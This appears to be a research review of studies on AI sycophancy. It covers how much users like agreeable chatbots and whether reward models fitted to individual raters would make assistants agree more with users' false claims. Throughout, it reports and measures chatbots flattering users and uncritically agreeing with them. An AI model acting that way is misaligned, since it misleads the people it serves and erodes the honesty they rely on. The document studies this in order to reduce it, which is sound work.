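*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy. The 1,510 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Before about two-thirds of these decisions, they discussed their options with a chatbot, either a baseline version designed to resemble ChatGPT or one also instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning.

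Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. On average, 65% wanted the same chatbot again, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version. These effects are very small. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised perceived usefulness by 0.18 points and the share wanting the same chatbot again by about 5 percentage points.

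A third experiment found a much larger effect in the other direction. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. On a five-point scale, participants rated it below the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But two deliberately sycophantic versions, one mild and one strong, did no better than the baseline.

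Setting the comparisons side by side mostly resolves the apparent contradiction. The table includes the live experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives.

| Experiment | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Told to treat the user's actions as unjustified | Told to treat them as justified | Intention to use it again 13% higher for the more agreeable one |
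| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Neutral or challenging | Told to support the user's views | 54.6% chose the more agreeable one out of three |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to put accuracy first | Ordinary model | Satisfaction 0.64 points higher for the more agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary model | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No significant difference |
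| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitation of ChatGPT | Told to build the user's confidence | Usefulness 0.07 points lower for the more agreeable one |

In the first three rows, the less agreeable assistant was more critical or more detached than an ordinary chatbot. In the last two, it was an ordinary chatbot, which is already fairly sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline conversations, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic version. Naveed and Fain's baseline agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on a benchmark where 50% would be neutral. So on average, people seem to prefer the usual amount of agreement to less, and to gain nothing from more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best.

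The task probably matters too. Someone describing a quarrel with a partner has more reason to want support than someone estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for AI help more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. No experiment in the table varied the degree of sycophancy across both personal and impersonal tasks, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

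People could also differ widely even when the average is close to zero. If half of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had been 10 points more likely to want the sycophantic version again and the other half 13 points less likely, the average would still be −1.5. Each participant was assigned each version in three or four tasks, so the same data could show whether some people consistently preferred one. Naveed and Fain's data can't show this because each participant used only one version.

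### Different kinds of sycophancy

Part of the conflict may come from treating sycophancy as one thing. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Their ratings separated into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation.

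In two samples of just under 300 people each, uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with readers' intention to use the chatbot (0.01 and 0.07). That intention correlated negatively with obsequiousness (−0.18 and −0.23) and positively with excitement (0.29 and 0.32). Prompts that make a chatbot more sycophantic tend to increase all three, so the effects of the features people like and dislike could largely cancel out.

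These participants were reading other people's conversations, which may explain why flattery put them off. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people enjoyed flattery from a computer even when they recognised it as insincere. If people enjoy flattery more when it is aimed at them, the spread in how much raters want agreement could differ between independent raters and users who rate their own conversations.

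A reward model fitted to only a few comparisons from one person who likes enthusiasm might also learn to reward agreement instead. In Rehani and colleagues' samples, chatbots that seemed more excited also seemed to agree more uncritically (correlations of 0.26 and 0.37).

### Who likes agreement

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Eder, Lechner and Jakesch had 1,000 people talk with assistants that expressed particular opinions and personality traits. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent and warm. Matching their personality had little or no effect. Liking agreement therefore seems common, but people differ in which opinions they want an assistant to agree with.

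A reward model trained on users with opposing opinions can satisfy all of them only by favouring whatever view each user expresses. A model fitted to one rater can learn that person's opinions directly, and may then reward answers that express them even when the prompt states no view. An audit that inserts random false claims into prompts could miss this form of sycophancy, because the rater would not believe most of those claims.

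Personality and background have so far explained little about who likes sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found no trait that significantly changed how much people favoured sycophantic replies, although gender, AI use and agreeableness predicted their ratings of the assistants overall. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Those tests covered outcomes such as people's inclination to seek advice from AI, but not which of the study's three assistants they chose.

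The tests could easily have missed moderate differences. In the live experiment with 800 people, sycophancy raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.20. If a trait divided the sample in half, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about twice as large, or 0.4. The effect could be 0.6 points in one half and 0.3 in the other, and the test would usually miss the difference.

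People's own accounts suggest that their circumstances affect how much they want agreement. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked LGBTQ+ people about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. Some participants complained that chatbots were "too pro-me" or acted like a "yes man". Others valued the validation, often because they lacked comparable support from other people.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found a similar division in Reddit posts from the second half of 2025. Some users resented the praise at the start of every reply and wrote prompts to suppress it, while people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation. These accounts fit poorly with the finding about weak social ties. But people who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so their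 posts show that both tastes exist but not how common each is.

### Whether the preference lasts

A reward model can usefully learn a person's taste for agreement only if that taste is stable. In *I had nobody to turn to*, one participant described chatbots as "pandering" and another complained of a "yes man", but both also valued chatbots as an affirming place to vent. The same person may want support after a bad day at work and criticism of a draft the next morning.

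A rater's deviation from the average has a lasting part and a part that changes from one session to the next. If a model learns each session's preference exactly, the share of a person's measured deviation that will carry over to a new session is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + υ²/m)

Here τ is the standard deviation of lasting differences between people, υ is the standard deviation of one person's changes between sessions, and m is the number of sessions. If we assume τ and υ are both 0.5, only half of the deviation measured in a single session will carry over to later ones, however many comparisons the person makes in it. With four sessions, the share rises to 80%. A personal reward model trained on one evening's ratings could therefore fit the person's mood that evening rather than their lasting preferences.

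Nobody appears to have measured υ for agreement. The closest evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong, but only 58.6% when it had been slight. Ignoring ties, a person would produce the first figure by choosing their usual favourite 85% of the time on each occasion, and the second by doing so 71% of the time. The sample is tiny and the subject is different, but preferences about agreement may be just as unreliable if they are usually slight.

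The average liking for sycophancy seems to last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either talked repeatedly with one assigned assistant or had none. Throughout the 12 sessions, people with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral or challenging one did. But this is evidence about the average μ, because nobody could switch assistants and so reveal whether their own preference had changed.

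### What people choose and what they say they want

People's stated wishes appear more stable than their choices. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the description still represented their preferences. This probably overstates the stability, because endorsing an old answer is easier than writing the same answer again. The descriptions also covered AI behaviour in general, and someone can sincerely ask for honesty while still rewarding agreement.

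There is some evidence that people say they want truthful AI but don't always prefer a model told to prioritise accuracy. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, yet their own participants preferred the ordinary model to the one told to prioritise accuracy. The participants were discussing contested policies and may have disliked the second model's tone, so their preference doesn't show that they knowingly chose errors. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from four versions of the model, including these two, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails.

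The gap also appears in what people want from AI as opposed to friends and family. When 228 people rated the importance of different kinds of support, they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). They valued practical information about equally from both. But when other participants chose among the three assistants, those who picked the sycophantic one mainly said it understood them.

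People may also mistake agreement for the objectivity they say they want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants called the sycophantic assistant objective or fair about as often as they did the one that told them they were wrong. If someone asks for honesty but keeps choosing the agreeable answer, an ordinary one-rater model will learn from the choices rather than the request.

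### People who prefer to be challenged

Individual fitting should reduce sycophancy for the 20–25% of people who chose the challenging assistant, if that choice reflects a lasting preference. In the earlier example based on hh-rlhf, the pooled assistant agreed on about 35% of false-stance prompts. Under the same training, an assistant fitted perfectly to a rater with a tilt of −0.5 would agree on about 1%. By the shrinkage formula, again with a standard deviation of 0.5, even six relevant comparisons from that rater would lower the expected tilt from the pool's 0.32 to about 0.10 and the rate of agreement to about 15%.

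However, wanting to be challenged is different from wanting to be corrected. The challenging assistant looked for flaws in whatever the user said, even when the user was right. Fein and colleagues' audit suggests that reward models commonly cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement. Fitting such a model to someone who enjoys arguing could teach an assistant to dispute true claims as well as false ones. To detect this, a developer would need to test the personal model on prompts in which the user is correct.

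## Reward models trained on one person's data: accuracy and side effects

When there is little data from the rater, the starting point for fitting strongly affects how much a personal reward model favours agreement. The main methods use different starting points.

### Where each kind of personal model starts

The simplest method is to train a separate reward model for each rater. Dong and colleagues did this from two starting points. For their accuracy tests, they started with LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta language model with no preference training, so any weight a reward model gave to agreement had to come from the rater's own labels. To look for side effects, they started with an existing reward model, so each personal copy began with all of that model's bias toward agreement.

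Another approach is to train one reward model for everybody, with an input that identifies the user whose preferences it should predict. This input can be a user label in front of the prompt or a learned vector, a list of numbers that summarises the user's past choices. Users share most of the model's parameters, so each user's agreement weight starts near the pool's and differs from it only as far as the label or vector changes the score. Li, Lipton and Leqi train their model on every choice both with the user's vector and with a generic one, so new users can use the generic vector to get the pool's preferences.

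*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a new user a weighted average of the vectors of existing users who made similar choices, so someone who dislikes flattery more than any existing user would probably get a reward model suited to people who dislike it less.

A developer can also fine-tune a pooled reward model briefly on one user's comparisons. The fine-tuned model starts with the pooled model's full bias toward agreement, and its bias stays close to that level when there is little data from the user.

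Some designs also restrict the directions in which a person's data can move the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, write user i's parameters as

Θᵢ = Θ₀ + B·Wᵢ

where Θ₀ is the starting model, B is a matrix learned from all users together, and Wᵢ belongs to the user. The user's choices can change the model only along the directions in B. If none of those directions affects agreement, the user keeps the starting bias however many comparisons they make.

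In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) score answers with a weighted sum of two base reward functions. They learn the starting weights from many users, then adjust them to each person in a single step. Suppose one base function favours short answers and gives agreement a weight of 1, while the other favours long answers and gives agreement a weight of 0. For a user who prefers short answers, the adjustment would put more weight on the first function and make the assistant more sycophantic, even though the user never made a choice about agreement.

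### Accuracy with simulated and real users

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches, including the ordinary pooled model, on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each of which is an existing reward model. Only TL;DR has human raters, the five annotators who had compared the most summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often four of the approaches correctly predicted unseen choices when they had the most training data.

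| Method | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS | TL;DR (real people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 74% | 49% | 64% |
| One model with user labels | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Separate model per user | 86% | 80% | 62% |
| One model with learned user vectors | 88% | 86% | 68% |

On P-SOUPS, the users' preferences cancel out, so the pooled model does no better than chance, as in the earlier example with agreement weights of −1, 0 and 1. Training a separate model for each user recovers the lost accuracy. Learned vectors, which also use other people's data, improve accuracy by up to 6 points more.

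With the real annotators, models trained on one person's data were slightly less accurate than the pooled model. Each annotator's choices matched the majority's 81% to 87% of the time, which left less to personalise.

Sharing data across users can also pull a model's predictions for an unusual user toward the pool's preferences. One Personal-LLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, compared with 57% for learned vectors and 71% for a separate model. Similarly, if a rater dislikes agreement but the other raters like it, any method that borrows from their data might leave some of the pool's bias in that rater's reward model.

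Brief fine-tuning on one user's data lowered accuracy. For new Personal-LLM users, the pooled model's accuracy was 74%, and it fell to between 71% and 73% after one pass over 30, 100 or 300 of the user's comparisons. With the same data, a method that had learned from other users how to generalise from a few examples reached 83% to 85%. However, new Personal-LLM users can be generated by blending the eight reward models, and a few choices may be enough to identify a blend, whereas real people's preferences are probably harder to infer.

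Cai and colleagues found only small gains from personalization on PRISM, the dataset of real chatbot ratings. The pooled model predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. Five earlier personalized methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, and Cai and colleagues' method scored 64.9% with the same underlying model. When they removed the shared starting point and fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy fell to 63.1%.

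They also report that accuracy averaged about 38% for the worst-served tenth of users. Chance could produce almost the same figure, so it doesn't show that the method fails for some people's tastes. If the model were right 65% of the time for everybody, and each person had ten test comparisons, the tenth with the lowest scores would average about 37%.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), a study of models that predict individual annotators' opinions of texts, provides better evidence that unusual raters are harder to model. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed more with others, while the number of labels a person supplied made no significant difference. These results are correlational, and annotators who often disagree may be harder to predict simply because they are less consistent. Still, models may be least accurate for the people whose liking for agreement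 is furthest from the average.

### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can lower performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. They tested the existing reward model on RewardBench before and after further training on each dataset. RewardBench is a collection of paired answers, and a good reward model should score the better answer in each pair higher.

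| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| Personal-LLM, separate | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| P-SOUPS, separate | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| TL;DR, separate | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |

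The separate models' 20-point loss on P-SOUPS was in ordinary chat. They lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and they lost nothing with the real annotators. The pooled models did worse than the separate ones in all twelve comparisons.

Further training on a narrow set of labels can therefore erode qualities that a broadly trained reward model had, but the experiment doesn't show that fitting to one person is the cause. Pooling may have done more damage on P-SOUPS because different users' labels contradict one another, while one user's labels are consistent. Training on contradictory labels changes the model without teaching it anything consistent.

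Such erosion could still affect sycophancy. In the knuckle example, the correcting answer led by 0.8 on accuracy and other qualities, and an agreement weight of 0.5 reduced the lead to 0.3. If fine-tuning on someone's style preferences halved the 0.8 but left the agreement weight unchanged, the reward tilt would move from −0.3 to +0.1. With β at 5 and a starting rate of 20%, training on the new tilt would raise agreement to about 29%, while training on the old one would have lowered it to 5%. A personal reward model could therefore become sycophantic even if its user had no preference for agreement. Fine-tuning might equally erode the agreement weight, which would have the opposite effect.

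Dong and colleagues did not measure agreement with the user, and their data would show little about one person's preference for it. The preferences built into P-SOUPS don't include agreement, and a Reddit summary has no user to agree with. The simulated users in Personal-LLM may well favour agreement, but they are reward models, which developers usually train on pooled labels, so a model fitted to one of them would copy the bias of many raters.

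No later study seems to have filled the gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy in personalised assistants in October 2026, but personalised them only by adding information about the user to the prompt.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to agreement

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher score, so it can stay the same when agreement bias changes a lot. Suppose that on a false-stance prompt, a pooled model scores the agreeing answer 0.3 higher than the other answer, and a personal model scores it 1.3 higher. Both models rank the agreeing answer first, so their accuracy is the same. But if the language model starts out agreeing 10% of the time and β is 1, training raises agreement to 13% with the pooled model and 29% with the personal one. The small accuracy gains with real raters therefore don't rule out large differences in sycophancy.

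A reward model's accuracy may also fail to predict how well it guides an assistant. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* using reward-guided decoding, which needs no retraining for each user. The language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the personal reward to each one's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

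On Reddit summaries, Rezk and colleagues checked how often this combined score ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one. More accurate reward models had only a weak tendency to do better on this test. The rank correlations were between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. On PRISM, the pooled reward model predicted 64.5% of choices, more than any of seven personal methods (49% to 63%).

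They then tested how well the reward models guided writing, using researchers' abstracts and their original titles. A pooled reward model picked the author's real title over another paper's 85% of the time, compared with 66% for one personal method. Yet when each guided the same 3-billion-parameter language model, the generated titles scored 45.1 on a 100-point measure of words shared with the real titles. The score without any reward model was 44.9, so the two scores matched largely because neither reward model had much effect. Putting relevant examples of the user's earlier preferences in the prompt worked better, scoring 46.8.

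The reward models' own scores were much more favourable. The pooled model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. A developer who used a personal reward model to grade its own assistant could make the same mistake with sycophancy, because a model that favours agreement would score more agreement as an improvement. The assistant therefore needs a separate test on false claims.

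These results don't rule out harm from a biased personal reward model, because reward-guided decoding is a weak form of optimisation here and titles leave little room for preference. Shapira and colleagues found that under best-of-N selection, the sign of the tilt did predict whether sycophancy rose or fell.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, are more optimistic about accuracy tests. They built pairs of answers that differ mainly in whether they meet one user's stated needs, ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and compared the ranking with how well the models worked under best-of-16 selection and reinforcement learning. Their test predicted the results better than earlier personal benchmarks did, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37. With six models, a correlation of 0.37 or higher would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.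 None of the six was a personal reward model, so the study tests the benchmark more than it tests individual fitting.

### Personal style with the same facts for everyone

A developer might keep the benefits of personalisation by fitting some preferences to the user and rewarding accuracy equally for everyone. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, propose a reward with three parts:

reward = truth + λ₁ × style fit − λ₂ × |truth − average truth across groups|

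The method scores each answer's truth against a known answer and its style against preferences assigned to a social group, such as an age group or occupation. In training, eight simulated people from different groups answer the same question, receive feedback on how their answers differ, and revise them over up to four rounds. The language model then learns mostly from the answers with high rewards, with extra weight on groups that are doing badly.

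The last term of the reward penalises unequal accuracy, so the incentive to be right depends on whether the other answers are correct. Suppose truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ₂ is 1. Being right rather than wrong then raises the reward by 1.875 when the other seven answers are correct, but by only 0.125 when they are wrong. The penalty works well if most groups already get correct answers, but it leaves little incentive for a group to be right when all the others are wrong.

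On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, *TriAlign* training raised a small model's accuracy from 67% to 80%. It also narrowed the gap between the average and the worst-served group from 7.5 points to 0.9, and improved style fit from 41% to 55%. Personalisation can thus improve without reducing accuracy. But ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers did almost as well on accuracy (79%) and the gap (1.0), so the special reward added little on this test. Its advantage was larger when the prompt stated the desired style (85% against 79%).

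Nguyen and colleagues simulated all their users and did not measure sycophancy. A truth reward added to real one-rater models would act like the single penalty for all raters described earlier, so the rater who most likes agreement would still get the most sycophantic assistant. The reward would also work only on questions with a known answer.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates each rater's bias to keep it out of the language model. The method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It adds a parameter for how much each rater favours some attribute of an answer, such as length. Because this parameter helps to explain the rater's choices, the language model can fit them while learning less of the bias.

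The first test of the new method used simulated annotators whose average bias toward an attribute was about 1 in log-odds. Ordinary training raised the attribute's frequency from 50% to 96%, an increase of 3.2 in log-odds, or roughly three times the bias in the labels. The new method removed 81% to 95% of that increase. With 227 real annotators, it removed about half of the length that ordinary training had added.

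Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit that would apply to agreement. Annotators' choices show how much more one annotator favours an attribute than another annotator does, but not how much of their shared liking is bias. Raising every annotator's bias by 1 and lowering the attribute's true value by 1 would leave every predicted choice the same. Someone therefore has to decide how often the assistant should show the attribute, and by default the method keeps the rate from before training. The obvious target for agreement with false claims is zero, but this method, like the penalty for agreement, depends on detecting such agreement reliably.

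## Separating shared from personal preference in real rating data

Eldagla and colleagues found that personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions. This is the closest that research on real ratings comes to supporting the view that fitting a reward model to one person adds little. Whether the finding applies to the bias toward agreement depends on what their method could have detected.

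### LoRe and its replication problem

The method builds on low-rank reward modeling, which Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, proposed as a way to learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. A frozen reward model first turns a prompt x and an answer y into e(x, y), a list of 4,096 numbers. User u's reward is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

All users share the matrix V, which has K columns. Each column is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space and acts as a simple reward function, such as one that favours short answers. The K numbers in w_u are the user's weights on these functions. K is usually 20 or less, so fitting a new user's model means learning only a few numbers.

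LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the only column rewarded agreement, the model would give every user the same preference for agreement. To represent someone who prefers correction, it would need a second column pointing the opposite way.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe, with fewer than four training examples per person on average, predicted 71.0% of unseen choices in the PRISM dataset, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. Cai and colleagues later tested their own method on the same dataset and found a gain of only half a percentage point.

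Eldagla and colleagues traced the problem to LoRe's released code. It stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Once both answers had the same format, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model without fitting. Private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated that the bug had also affected their published figures.

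The 71% should therefore not be taken as evidence that a few ratings reveal a person's tastes. On Reddit summaries, LoRe's reported advantage over pooling was smaller, at 2.8 points with 150 comparisons per rater. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun that test, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold in a rerun.

### A shared term and a personal term

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, keeps the formula for r_u but writes each user's weights as

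w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's deviation from it. This extends the earlier split of an agreement weight into μ and dᵢ to every kind of preference. Weights can be negative, so one column can represent both a rater who likes agreement and one who dislikes it. Setting every δ_u to zero gives everyone the same reward model, whose direction in the 4,096-dimensional space is V w̄.

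Fitting looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable, minus a penalty:

λ_pop ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖V δ_u‖² over users)

The first part discourages a large shared reward, and the second discourages large personal deviations. Raising λ_δ moves each rater's estimated reward closer to the shared one, much as the shrinkage formula does when data are scarce. The researchers chose the strength of both penalties by the model's accuracy on a separate set of choices. For λ_δ they tried values from 0.001 to 10 and chose 10, the largest, so the method worked about as well or better when it held personal deviations close to zero.

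### Who rated what in PRISM

The method requires a record of who made each choice, which Community Alignment and PRISM both provide. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including census-matched samples of 300 each in Britain and the United States. According to *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in 2023. They could talk about anything, about something that reflected their values, or about something controversial in their community.

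In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model and rated two of its replies at each later turn. The people who wrote the prompts therefore also rated the replies, which is called author-coupled labelling. The prompts were often about subjects on which people have strong views, so PRISM may be well suited to studying the bias toward agreement.

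PRISM's replies make it less suitable for this question. The models had instructions to use fewer than 50 words, which leaves little room to explain why a user is wrong. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to compare the paired replies in several datasets, and found that PRISM's often differ in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion or declines to take a position. A rater's preference for engagement reveals little about whether they would want to be corrected. Zhang and colleagues also found PRISM's replies too similar for standard training methods to learn some of the main ways in which people's values differ.

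### What the personal terms added

Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 English-language annotators in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The original Skywork-family reward model predicted 64.0% of unseen choices, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 3 percentage points more. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction.

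Personal deviations still added nothing when the researchers set the penalty λ_δ to zero, so the penalty doesn't explain this result. They also added nothing when the researchers looked only at the 37 annotators with at least 250 pairs. LoRe, fitted to the same data, largely memorised it, predicting 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, which is less than the original reward model predicted.

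The researchers then fixed V and w̄ using 140 annotators and learned only a new δ_u for each of the other 60. The table shows accuracy on those 60 annotators' unseen choices, with the standard deviation over three runs in the last column.

| Pairs from each new person | Shared direction only | With personal deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
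| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the new person never helped. The loss with five pairs is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be partly chance. But we would expect a loss if the deviations mostly fitted noise, as in the earlier example with three identical raters.

The result was the same on PRISM, which had 1,029 users with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. The shared direction predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model, but a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than another user's direction did. PRISM has much less data per person than Community Alignment, so its null result is weaker evidence.

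A blind test with PRISM participants also found only a small benefit from individual fitting. In *PRISM-X*, 530 returning participants talked with several assistants, including one trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that had also learned a vector for each participant. Both training methods adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the untuned model, and the personal version only 1.5 points above the pooled one.

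On a 1-to-10 sycophancy scale, an AI grader scored the two tuned assistants 0.50 points higher than the others. That figure combines the pooled and personal versions, so it doesn't show whether the personal vectors contributed. The researchers have released the conversations, and comparing the two versions' scores would be an unusually direct test of individual fitting with real people.

### Whether the method could have found personal tastes

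A method that could never detect personal preferences would also produce a null result. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users who each liked some traits of an answer and disliked others. These users often made opposite choices between the same two answers. On one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52% of choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by an average of 40 points, compared with about zero on the real datasets.

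They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They divided its users into two groups with opposite tastes and altered the difference between each pair of answers so that it carried a signal about the user's taste. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the signal to 83% with it. So PRISM has enough data per person to detect at least some kinds of personal preference.

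Both controls were easier than real data, though. The simulated users were perfectly consistent, and the researchers excluded pairs where a user had almost no preference. In the PRISM test, the planted signal was half as long as the typical difference between two answers. If those differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically account for only 1/64 of their length, so the planted signal would be about 32 times as large as the difference along a random direction. This was the weakest nonzero signal they tested, and it was present in every pair. The controls therefore make strong, constantly relevant differences between raters unlikely, but provide little evidence about mild preferences or ones that rarely matter.

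Movva and colleagues found personal differences in Community Alignment. They identified features that distinguish paired answers, then estimated how much each feature's weight varies between annotators. The weight on paragraphs over bulleted lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Annotators generally preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this one preference from 16 conversations per person raised AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks likely choices above unlikely ones, by up to 1.1%.

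The two results are compatible. Movva and colleagues learned one number per person for a feature they already knew to be divisive, while Reward Basis Decomposition usually had to learn several at once, with no prior information about where people differ. A small but real preference is easier to find when researchers know which feature to test, which suggests measuring the preference for agreement separately instead of relying on a general method to find it.

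No other feature's standard deviation across raters exceeded 0.22. One of these features, framing things optimistically and omitting criticism, resembles flattery. But the estimates are per standard deviation of the feature itself, which makes rare features look less divisive, and this one occurs in about 10% of the data. If it is either present or absent in an answer, a limit of 0.22 still allows a spread among raters of about 0.7 in log-odds on pairs where only one answer has it.

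### What the shared direction encodes

Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction for Community Alignment with directions for eleven named concepts, including sycophancy. They found each concept's direction by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differed in that concept, then averaging the differences.

The shared direction had a cosine similarity of −0.03 with sycophancy, just within the range that random directions produce. Its similarities with confidence (0.08), helpfulness (0.06) and fluency (0.06) were larger but still small. The original reward model's similarity with sycophancy was −0.40. At face value, the original model penalises sycophancy, while the preferences these annotators share neither reward nor penalise it. This would fit the very small agreement gap in Community Alignment.

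There are several reasons to be cautious about that reading. Concept directions depend on which model writes the examples. When the researchers repeated six of the concepts with a second model, the two directions for repetition were partly opposed (a similarity of −0.25). They did not repeat sycophancy. The eleven concepts also overlap so much that they amount to about three and a half independent directions. The original reward model's similarity with sycophancy is almost the same as its similarity with repetition (−0.39), so both may partly measure a dislike of poor answers. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models still favour many of a user's wrong suggestions.

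Cosine similarity is also a poor guide to how a reward model scores real answers. The shared direction and the original reward model have a cosine similarity of only 0.05, yet their scores on Community Alignment correlate at 0.75. This can happen because answers vary much more along some directions than others, and cosine similarity doesn't account for that. A similarity of −0.03 with sycophancy therefore doesn't rule out a substantial reward tilt on false-stance prompts.

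The researchers also compared only the shared direction with the concepts, not real users' personal directions, so the paper contains no estimate of how much people differ in their liking for sycophancy.

### How a taste for agreement could go unnoticed

By a rough calculation, a taste for agreement would have little effect on overall accuracy. Only about 3% of all pairs in Community Alignment are directly relevant (13% of the 22% that involve a claim, using the figures cited earlier from Bhattacharjee and colleagues).

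The typical annotator's 225 pairs include about 135 for training, of which roughly four would be relevant. If agreement weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed earlier, four pairs recover about a fifth of a person's deviation from the average. Even if nothing else distinguished the answers, this would improve accuracy by about 4 percentage points on the relevant pairs and about 0.12 points overall, which is less than the ±0.19-point variation between the researchers' runs. With a standard deviation of 1, the overall gain would be about 0.35 points, which the researchers might have noticed.

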